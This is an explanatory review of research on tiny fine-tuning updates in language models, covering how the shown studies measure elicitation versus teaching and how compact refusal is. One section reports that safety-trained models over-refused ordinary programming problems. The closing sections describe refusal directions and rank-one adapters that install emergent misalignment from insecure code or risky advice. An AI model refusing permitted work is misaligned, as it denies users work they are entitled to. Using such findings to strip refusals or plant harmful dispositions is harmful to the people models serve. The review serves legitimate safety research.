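Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style. Longer answers are the obvious candidate for this change in style, because a model that writes out more steps does more computation before giving a result. In their runs, training more numbers tended to produce both longer answers and higher rewards. A few numbers could plausibly encode an instruction as simple as "write longer solutions".

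Fine-tuning may also improve scores quickly by teaching the answer format before it teaches the task itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in a toy model.

The results also depend on the model family. With 100 trained numbers, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K, compared with 60% for a Llama model of about the same size. Training fewer than five numbers barely improved Llama. In general, Qwen models needed about a tenth as many numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention differences in architecture or pretraining as possible reasons, and cite recent evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

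The trained numbers can't contain the answers, because 208 bits spread over 8,523 training problems is about a fortieth of a bit per problem. But the numbers could make the model more likely to use solutions it memorised in pretraining, and GSM8K and MATH500 are old enough for that to be a real concern. Testing on problems written after the model's release would help settle whether this is happening.

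### Why larger models need fewer numbers

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance, not just a smaller fraction of their weights. This threshold can favour larger models unfairly, because they start closer to their best performance. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 88.2% before this training, which is already 96% of the 91.7% it scored when fully trained.

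Comparing the models by their share of full training's improvement on the six-test average avoids this problem and shows the same trend. Training 16 numbers gave the 3B model 29% of that improvement, while training 13 gave the 7B model 66%. The 3B model reached 80% with about 250 numbers, still less than the 7B model reached with 196.

The most likely explanation, given by Aghajanyan and colleagues, is that a larger pretrained model already has more of what the task requires. *Bits That Count* (2026) supports this with its finding that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. A larger number of weights doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since Li and colleagues found that larger networks starting from random weights needed as many numbers as smaller ones.

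Results also differed between models of the same size. Training 196 numbers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialised for mathematics, only 29% of the improvement from full training, while the general version got 87%. The specialised model had more to gain, as full training raised its average on six tests from 37.2% to 59.5%. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of weights may be trainable for many tasks with a handful of numbers, but they tested no models near that size.

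### Programming, general knowledge and databases

Morris and colleagues tested TinyLoRA only on mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended it to programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries). They used Qwen3.5-4B and trained 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, 3,984 in total.

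Zhu and colleagues used RL only on a much larger adapter, a rank-64 LoRA, and then trained the small one to imitate it through on-policy distillation. The model with the small adapter (the student) writes its own answers, the model with the larger one (the teacher) supplies a probability for each token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. Finally, they rounded each of the small adapter's 3,984 numbers to one of five values.

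| Domain | Size of the update in bits |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,726 |
| Programming | 3,426 |
| General knowledge | 3,710 |
| Text-to-SQL | 7,987 |

All four updates fit in less than a kilobyte and kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training adjusted the same number of values in each domain, but in programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of them ended up at the same near-zero value, so these two updates compress further than the others.

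Zhu and colleagues wanted small updates because they allow a guarantee about new problems. Suppose a dataset has m problems drawn at random, the model answers each of them n times, and the update takes C bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on new problems from the same source is at least its measured accuracy minus

(1 + √(1/n)) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

The more bits an update has, the more possible updates there are, and the more likely one of them is to do well on the dataset by luck. For mathematics, with C = 7,726, m = 456,285, n = 64 and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts 8.6 points. For an update of a million bits, it would subtract 98 points and guarantee almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample of the problems, which subtracts about two more points.

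The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy, so the small updates produced real improvements on problems they had not been fitted to. But the guarantee doesn't show whether an improvement comes from a new skill or better formatting. The largest gain was in Text-to-SQL, where accuracy rose from about 4% to 64%. The test rejected any query that the model did not put between specified markers. A modern model that scores 4% may well be failing at the format or at the unfamiliar procedure of querying the database over several turns, rather than at writing SQL.

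The same doubt applies to the results across domains. The update trained on mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge to 25.9 points above the untrained model's, the largest such gain for any pair of domains. Zhu and colleagues suggest that mathematical training produces broadly useful representations. However, both domains required the final answer inside the same "boxed" command, so learning to use it could explain part of the gain. It can't explain all the gains across domains, because the updates trained on programming and Text-to-SQL also raised accuracy on general knowledge. Text-to-SQL training didn't help with mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4 points below the untrained model's.

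### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

With very few trained numbers, RL did much better than supervised fine-tuning in Morris and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K alone. These are the percentage scores of Qwen2.5-7B, starting from 76%:

| Numbers trained | RL | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained numbers. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL does to reach the same performance.

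They attribute the gap to the information in the training signal. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every token of a given solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so a small update uses some of its limited capacity on those details. In RL, the useful information is in the rewards. Each reward carries at most one bit, so the roughly 90,000 answers sampled in the GSM8K training give at most 90,000 bits. Details of the answers that are unrelated to the reward vary at random from one sample to the next, so their effects tend to cancel out.

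Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Their distillation gave the student a signal on every token, which is far more information than one reward per answer, yet on mathematics it produced training rewards 10% higher than direct RL with TinyLoRA over the same number of steps. A dense signal evidently isn't an obstacle in itself, even for a very small update.

In both distillation and RL, the model learns from text it wrote itself, whereas Morris and colleagues' supervised training used solutions from elsewhere. They acknowledge that this difference might matter. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also leaves most weights unchanged, which suggests that it does. One could test this directly by training 13 numbers with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. If that closed most of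 the gap, the source of the text would matter more than the use of rewards.

The distillation result also shows that direct training can miss a good small update. Distillation found a good set of values for the 3,984 numbers, but direct RL didn't find one as good in the same number of steps.

### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning can bring out reasoning with a small update, though one larger than TinyLoRA's. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Their LoRA made a separate rank-one change to each of the seven matrices in each of the 64 layers, 448 changes in all. It has fewer than 10 million trained numbers, which is less than 0.03% of the model's weights but several hundred thousand times as many as the 13 in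 the TinyLoRA update.

The paper compares the adapter with full fine-tuning on the same examples. The comparison also covers subjects other than mathematics, because it includes GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Test | Before training | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
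| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The shares are less precise than they look. The three versions solved 7, 15 and 18 of the 30 AIME problems, and the adapter got only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions right than full fine-tuning did. Still, a rank of one in each matrix was enough for most of the improvement on all three tests.

An adapter this simple is also easier to inspect than a full update. A rank-one change adds a(b · x) to a matrix's output, where a and b are fixed vectors and x is the input. The number b · x measures how strongly the change acts on a token, so 448 such numbers describe what the whole adapter does at each token. Ward and colleagues collected the passages where each number was largest and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. One of the 448 components responded consistently to the word "Wait",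 which reasoning models often write before they check or revise a step. Others responded to mathematical symbols. Compared with ordinary MLP neurons, the components responded more often to answers, problem instructions and phrases that organise an argument.

Switching off all the attention components lowered the scores but left them above the original model's. Switching off all the MLP components lowered them more, and on one test the model did worse than before training. Ward and colleagues also tried to produce the behaviour directly by adding the adapter's directions to the model's internal state, but the results were inconclusive. The additions had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal size, and the model then tended to keep writing "Wait" and going back over its work.

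## Does a small update show that the capability was already there?

A small update doesn't by itself show that the capability was already there. It shows that the frozen weights supply most of what the task requires, but only if the task would take a long description without them. Even then, the model may have had the components of the skill without being able to use them together. To measure how much was missing, researchers have counted how many more bits of information a model needs before it can do a task. In controlled experiments, these counts distinguish known skills from new ones, but a new skill can also require few bits if it is simple.

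### What 208 bits leave unexplained

The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up 208 bits. That is too few to describe how to solve competition mathematics, so it seems the skill must lie in the frozen weights. One could draw the same inference from the few randomly chosen parameters trained in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*.

Using those 208 bits requires other components too, and the skill might come from one of them. TinyLoRA spreads its trained numbers over the model through fixed random matrices. A generator produces these matrices from a seed without reference to any task, so they can't contain mathematics. Trying many seeds and keeping the best could add a little information, but choosing among 1,000 seeds adds less than 10 bits. The directions that TinyLoRA recombines come from the frozen weights, so they add nothing that the model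 lacks.

The training procedure processes far more than 208 bits of text, but it changes only 13 numbers, so it can only pick one of 2^208 possible updates. The rest of the information in the data is lost. Each reward carries only about one bit anyway, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives as the reason that small LoRA ranks suffice for RL. In pretraining, each token can carry up to log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why RL works despite this gap.

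One answer is that the model already wrote correct solutions some of the time and training made them more frequent. RL can reward a correct solution only after the model has written one. Morris and colleagues sampled four answers per problem in each pass through GSM8K, so if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it would produce a correct answer to that problem in only about 4% of passes.

However, using RL doesn't guarantee that training only brought out capabilities the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviours more likely that the model could already reach, and creation as expanding the set of behaviours it can reach. Both supervised fine-tuning and RL can do either. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may teach behaviours that the model would never have produced,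 while RL that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify existing ones.

That leaves the frozen weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues supply the inequality that makes the argument exact. Their task complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the model at hand. If C(T_δ) is the length needed without any model, then

C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant,

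where K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights. The inequality holds because one can always print the weights first and then run the short program. If a task takes a billion bits without a model and a few thousand with one, the weights must supply nearly all of the billion. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model contains about a task as the difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

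The conclusion therefore depends on C(T_δ) being large, and they have no way to estimate it. It isn't large for every task. In Li and colleagues' experiments on intrinsic dimension, training about 750 numbers was enough for a network of random weights to reach 90% of its normal accuracy on handwritten digits. Those numbers take up 3 KB at 32 bits each. So few were enough because recognising digits fairly well is a task with a short description, not because the random weights could already do it.

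### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that "alignment" (here, training it to follow instructions) teaches it which format to use with users. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 in a paper on LIMA, a model they had fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. Supporters have since cited evidence that fine-tuning works with few examples or few trained parameters, and that a well-designed prompt sometimes works without any training.

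Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) argued that the superficial alignment hypothesis is incomplete because scores on some tasks kept rising when models were fine-tuned on far more than a few examples.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests the hypothesis more directly. It counts knowledge as superficial if it can be added by changing only the model's final linear layer, which turns internal vectors into scores for the next token. In a 7-billion-weight model, such a change cut a toxicity score from 0.77 to zero but raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the fully aligned model. The researchers conclude that alignment also involves deeper knowledge.

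Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that superficial knowledge need not be confined to one layer. When they trained only the final layer of OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the best ones they had found by other means. The final layer of a model this size has hundreds of millions of weights, so training only that layer isn't a small change either.

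They restate the hypothesis to mean that, for many tasks of practical interest and a fairly high score δ, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low. They decline to say how high or how low. Tying complexity to a score answers the critics, since the same task can have low complexity at 70% accuracy and high complexity at 90%. It also weakens the hypothesis, which originally held that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and now holds only that pretraining greatly shortens what remains to be specified.

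### How long the remaining message is

Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs using three strategies, one for each kind of evidence. A program could contain a prompt, training examples and code that trains the model on them, or the weights of a LoRA adapter. The Python script counted toward a program's length, but standard libraries did not. They also used the model itself to compress any text in the program, so text that the model predicts well adds very little to the length.

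The models in the table had only been pretrained. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as writing only in lowercase, and BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation.

| Model | Task | Score | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| OLMo3-32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 KB) |
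| OLMo3-7B | English to French | 34.43 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| OLMo3-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | about 5 million bits (625 KB) |
| OLMo3-7B | IFEval | 68.5% | about 25 million bits (3.1 MB) |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 58.4% | about 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) |

Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Adaptation using 4,358 bits brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2%, and most of those bits are code. The scripts for prompting and for training on examples take up 2,832 to 3,704 bits, which leaves about 650 to 1,500 bits for everything specific to grade-school mathematics.

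At these lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts with a few worked examples. If a prompt is enough to get the model to do a task, the model already had the capability, because its weights didn't change. The program's length in bits adds little to this conclusion.

Longer programs are harder to interpret because a program can train the model on examples when the recipient runs it, and that training may give the model new abilities. The program that gets OLMo3-7B's best score on GSM8K is about a thousand times as long as the shortest prompts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' framework doesn't define a program length at which bringing out an existing skill becomes teaching a new one.

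The number of bits needed also rises steeply with the target score. For OLMo3-32B, the last 6.2 points on GSM8K took about 275 times as many bits as all the earlier gains combined. Much larger programs brought no substantial further gain.

The figure for SmolLM3 is probably far too high. Fifty billion bits is the size of the entire model at 16 bits per weight, so the best result evidently came from storing a fully fine-tuned copy. In principle, a program over a thousand times shorter would reach the same score by storing the training data and repeating the training exactly.

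Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten programs by combining two strategies. They stored a few batches of examples and a few trained numbers that set how strongly each batch's update acts on each layer. The combination didn't improve on their earlier results. They leave open whether the earlier results were already close to the minimum or this attempt was a poor one.

### What post-training adds to the starting model

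The same experiments on models from different stages of training are good evidence that pretraining supplies something essential, and that the search for programs wasn't creating the skill from the fine-tuning data alone. With randomly initialised weights, no program got OLMo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the best program reached 67.6% with pretrained weights.

Post-training (the fine-tuning and RL that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) then made the programs much shorter. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for its best score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

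Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making accessible what the model had learned in pretraining. However, the post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which they acknowledge could partly explain the effect. Post-training was also extensive, using about 150 GB of text for SmolLM3 and 180 GB for OLMo3-7B. A model already trained on a task needs few further bits to do it, whether that training taught the skill or only made it accessible.

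Morris and colleagues got the 13-number result by starting from versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. Even if the mathematical skill was already in the frozen weights, post-training may have put it there. Tiny updates to such models are therefore weak evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is about pretraining.

### Counting the bits a model absorbs

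Task complexity measures how short a finished program can be. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much a model learns from its training data that helps it with new data. They explain their measure, excess description length (EDL), with an example in which two people, Alice and Bob, have identical copies of a model and the same training questions, but only Alice has the answers.

Alice sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so surprising answers are expensive. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. At the end, Bob has Alice's fine-tuned model without her having sent any weights. EDL is the total cost of the answers minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

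EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on answer i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss per answer on new questions.

Suppose that every question has eight possible answers and the model gives equal probability to eight rules for choosing among them. If each rule gives a different answer to the first question, that answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode. It identifies the right rule, so every later answer needs no more bits and the EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow. If the answers are random, each one takes 3 bits to encode during training and 3 bits afterwards, so the EDL is zero. Memorising the random answers doesn't add to the EDL because it doesn't help with new questions.

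Now suppose that the model must learn 100 unrelated facts, and that questions about them come up at random. Each fact costs 3 bits the first time and nothing afterwards. After n examples, the chance that a particular fact has not come up is 0.99ⁿ, so the expected EDL is

300 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) − 3n × 0.99ⁿ.

| Examples | Choosing a known rule: total bits | Per example | Learning 100 facts: total bits | Per example |
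|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

When the model only has to choose a rule, the EDL per example falls from the start. When it has to learn facts, the EDL per example rises until the model has seen most of them, then falls. Donoway and colleagues propose the first pattern as the signature of elicitation and the second as the signature of teaching. At 10 examples, the total EDL is smaller for learning facts than for choosing a rule, so a single small measurement could mislead.

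Their claim that a label with little entropy can carry many bits about which rule is right does not hold on average, because the information a label gives about anything is at most the label's own entropy. One label can remove 10 bits of uncertainty by excluding 1,023 of 1,024 equally likely rules, but only if the model gave that label a probability of 1/1,024, in which case the label takes 10 bits to send. This strengthens the case for elicitation when a single example that takes few bits to send brings out a skill. For an ideal learner, a 2-bit example can settle on the right rule only if that rule already had a probability of about a quarter.

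### Elicitation and teaching in experiments

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance. The main experiments cover Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how they learned a task that depended on it. Teaching the skill first reduced the information thresholds for the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern switched from teaching to elicitation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels as a control, the EDL fell to nearly zero, which shows that the measure responds to learnable structure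 and not just to the amount of training.

Since the researchers knew what they had taught, this is strong evidence that a model needs less information to learn a task when it has prior knowledge. Inferring prior knowledge from how little information a task took is riskier. In the example above, learning a single new fact takes 3 bits, the same as choosing among eight known rules, and the EDL per example falls in the same way. The patterns distinguish elicitation from teaching only when the new skill has many parts. That is plausible for competition mathematics or laboratory planning, but less so for a new output format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, so that learning the format doesn't inflate the measurement.

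*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict when a small adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning. This happens when the adapter has to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, while the threshold for teaching is above 1 bit. It seems odd that a parameter's limit should depend on whether the skill is new, and Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still an open question.

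Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write*, measured the storage capacity of LoRA adapters at about two bits per trained parameter. If that held for TinyLoRA, its 13 parameters would store about 26 bits, out of the 208 they take up. Even more of the skill would then have to come from the frozen weights.

EDL can't yet resolve the case of the 13 numbers, because Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning and say that extending it to RL needs further work. The result also depends on the training algorithm, since a badly chosen learning rate can make the same data appear to take more bits to encode.

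### Guarantees from small updates

Zhu and colleagues compressed RL updates to less than a kilobyte and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the updates' small size. They write that their method gives the base model new capabilities that generalise beyond the training data. Their evidence is that the guaranteed accuracy on new problems was higher than the base model's accuracy in all four domains.

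The guarantee comes from counting possible updates. For one update fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on m random problems exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Training chooses the update after seeing the problems, however, so the guarantee has to cover every update that training might have chosen. Zhu and colleagues divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all possible updates and give longer ones smaller shares. In simplified form, an update of C bits gets a share of δ × 2^−C. Setting this equal to exp(−2mt²) gives

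t = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For the mathematics update, t is 7.7 percentage points. The full formula subtracts 8.6 points, and nearly all of the extra 0.9 points is an allowance for randomness in the model's answers.

The derivation doesn't use any information about what the untrained model could do, so it would give the same guarantee for an update that taught a new skill as for one that brought out an old skill, provided that both had the same length and measured accuracy. The guarantee rules out luck as the explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't show whether the update taught the skill or elicited it.

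A finished update of under a kilobyte can depend on a search that used much more capacity. Zhu and colleagues trained small adapters to imitate larger ones, and the small adapters were on average 14,796 times as compressible. When the researchers skipped the imitation step and trained the small adapters directly with RL, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

### Short messages that are hard to find

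Task complexity has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit the time taken to find a program or to run it. For example, perfect chess has a short description even without a model. A few lines of code could search every possible line of play to the end, although nobody can run that program to completion. A low C(T_δ | θ) could therefore in principle reflect a lot of computation by the program rather than an ability in the weights. This isn't a concern for TinyLoRA, because a model with the 13 numbers added runs much like the original, except that it writes longer answers.

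Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to assess the release of open models. If the weights contain little information about a dangerous task, publishing them doesn't make that task easier. But they can't estimate C(T_δ), and even a large amount of information wouldn't show that the model could easily be made to perform the task.

A small update can be hard to find even when the capability is already there. Suppose a developer encrypts a model's weights with a 128-bit key and publishes the result. The published file contains every capability, and running the model requires only the key and the decryption code. Anyone without the key would have to search up to 2^128 possibilities. Real fine-tuning is much easier than that because gradients guide the search. To measure how much easier, researchers need tests that try to recover a capability and record the data and computation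 used.

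## How small is the footprint of refusal?

A rank-one change to 16 matrices, with about 300,000 trained numbers, was enough to teach a 14-billion-weight reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. But refusal determines only whether the model answers a request, not whether it has the knowledge to answer it, so the footprint of refusal doesn't indicate how many weights hold that knowledge.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in many open chat models depends largely on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) qualifies that result. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that safety-relevant weights make up about 3% of the parameters, or 2.5% of the ranks, in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. In a 7-billion-weight model, 3% is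 about 200 million weights, more than eight times the size of the coding region in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal is therefore not especially compact by number of weights, although a direction in the same 7-billion-weight model takes only 4,096 numbers to specify.

### Why a yes-or-no decision can be compact

A rank-one change to a matrix adds a term a(b · x) to its output, so an input x with a large component along b pushes the output along a. If harmful requests give x a large component along b, and later layers turn a push along a into a refusal, then one pair of vectors is enough to determine whether the model refuses. Covering more kinds of harmful request takes no extra parameters as long as they also give x a large component along b, because they all get the same response.

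Knowledge takes more space than refusal because different questions need different answers. In the earlier example of 100 unrelated facts, each fact added 3 bits, whereas a rule to decline every question stays the same length however many questions there are. The same difference appears in weight edits, where the rank of a MEMIT update can grow with the number of facts it inserts.

Only the mechanism that triggers refusal is small. Judging whether a request is harmful can take a lot of knowledge, for example about chemicals or fraud, but a pretrained model already has much of it, and b only has to use the result. Joad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that separates a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal.

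Trained adapters are often about this simple. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines the vectors that a LoRA adapter adds to a model's internal state at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage. Nearly all of the 40 vectors lay along the same line, so the adapter had in effect learned to add one fixed vector in varying amounts.

### Training refusal with rank-one updates

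Training a model to reason at length often weakens its earlier safety training. Retraining it to refuse harmful requests then tends to lower its reasoning scores, a drop known as the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether a smaller update would avoid this drop.

The researchers fine-tuned three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion) on harmful requests paired with refusals. They either changed every weight or trained rank-one LoRA adapters on the MLP matrices alone. After each pass through the data, they tested the model on problems in mathematics, science and programming, and on 310 prohibited requests, with another model judging whether the responses to those requests were safe.

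Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. The rank-one adapters made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. Some scores fell slightly, such as the 14B model's on programming and the 8B model's on AIME, while the 7B model improved across the tests. The results followed the same pattern on a second safety test, which covered 14 categories of harm.

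Some of the safety tax came from refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming problems unless the test made them start with code. A lower programming score after safety training may therefore reflect a greater tendency to refuse as well as a loss of skill.

They also looked for the smallest adapter that would work. Of the ranks they tried in the 14B model, rank one gave the best trade-off between safety and AIME scores, and nearly the best between safety and GPQA scores. Adapting one of the three MLP matrices in 16 of the 48 layers worked as well on AIME and GPQA as adapting that matrix in every layer, and only slightly worse on programming. Each of these matrices is 5,120 by 13,824, so a rank-one change to it has 18,944 trained numbers. The 16 changes have 303,104 in total, about 0.002% of the model's weight count, but they can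 alter 1.1 billion weights.

Full fine-tuning on the same data produced a much more complex update. Its stable rank, which counts components but gives little weight to weak ones, was about 40 to 100 in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that the unnecessary components damaged reasoning, and they analysed a simplified linear model to see how this could happen.

In that model, an old task and a new task use separate parts of the input, and LoRA trains only on the new one. If the new task needs rank r_new and the adapter has a rank r at least that high, the loss on the old task is at most about

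C × (r − r_new) / D,

where D is the stable rank of the old task's matrix and C is the loss from always answering zero. An adapter with exactly the right rank does almost no damage. Spare rank goes into deleting the largest components of the old matrix, because on the new task's data those components only turn noise into errors. With three spare ranks, an old task with a stable rank of 100 would lose at most 3% of C, but one with a stable rank of 4 could lose up to 75%.

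According to the theory, LoRA works best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to refuse. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They attribute this to instruction following being a simpler ability than reasoning, but they assumed that difference without measuring it. The model also has less than a quarter as many weights as their smallest reasoning model, which could explain the failure equally well.

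The rank-one adapters may also have mostly restored an existing tendency to refuse rather than created a new one. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests before any safety training.

### One direction or several

Even if one direction is enough to control refusal, a model may have others that would do as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole families of such directions in models from the Gemma 2 (Google), Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series. Each family is a cone, the set of all vectors

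λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ... + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another, and every direction in the cone should control refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. A plausible reason is that their internal vectors have more entries (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model), which leaves room for more directions at right angles to one another.

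Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because suppressing one may weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that hardly influenced each other anywhere in the network. They found several and take this as evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, though the directions found later in the search had weaker effects. They caution that using the same target responses to find every direction may have kept the search from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

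These results don't raise the known footprint of refusal, because any one direction in a cone has an effect by itself. More dimensions mean more alternative directions, much as deleting any one of several different sets of weights could stop Llama from coding.

Joad and colleagues compared different reasons for refusing. They measured a direction in the model's internal vectors for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and tasks the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. They call many of the directions substantially dissimilar, but the directions are much more similar than random ones, which would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size in the model's 3,584-dimensional space. If each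 refusal direction were the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part of its own, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that the shared part made up half of its squared length.

Pushing the model along any of the 11 directions made it refuse more. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. Some made it say that it isn't human, while others made it cite the law or say that the request was unclear. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. Differences are hard to detect when a model refuses nearly everything, but refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together at lower strengths.

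They then broke the model's internal activity into simpler features and found a core set of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to certain topics or styles. Refusals for different reasons were also partly separable. When the researchers suppressed safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had been refusing for other reasons, such as missing information.

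### Other dispositions in rank-one adapters

Rank-one adapters can also install harmful dispositions. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a single rank-one adapter, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice.

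A smaller adapter can have a broader effect than a larger one. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks and asked it questions unrelated to code. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In separate runs with full fine-tuning, it was 0.3%.

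Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it instead amplifies a general "misaligned persona" that the model already has, which also makes insecure code more likely. On this account, the update is small because it relies on something already in the model, and the same may be true of a rank-one update for refusal.

Each adapter result comes from one run, and the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so rank may not be the only cause of the pattern. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at rank one. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, so a large update can still cause misalignment.

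Rao and colleagues found that some apparent changes in disposition depended on superficial features of the data. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, and it then seemed hard to misalign again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign the recovered model again.

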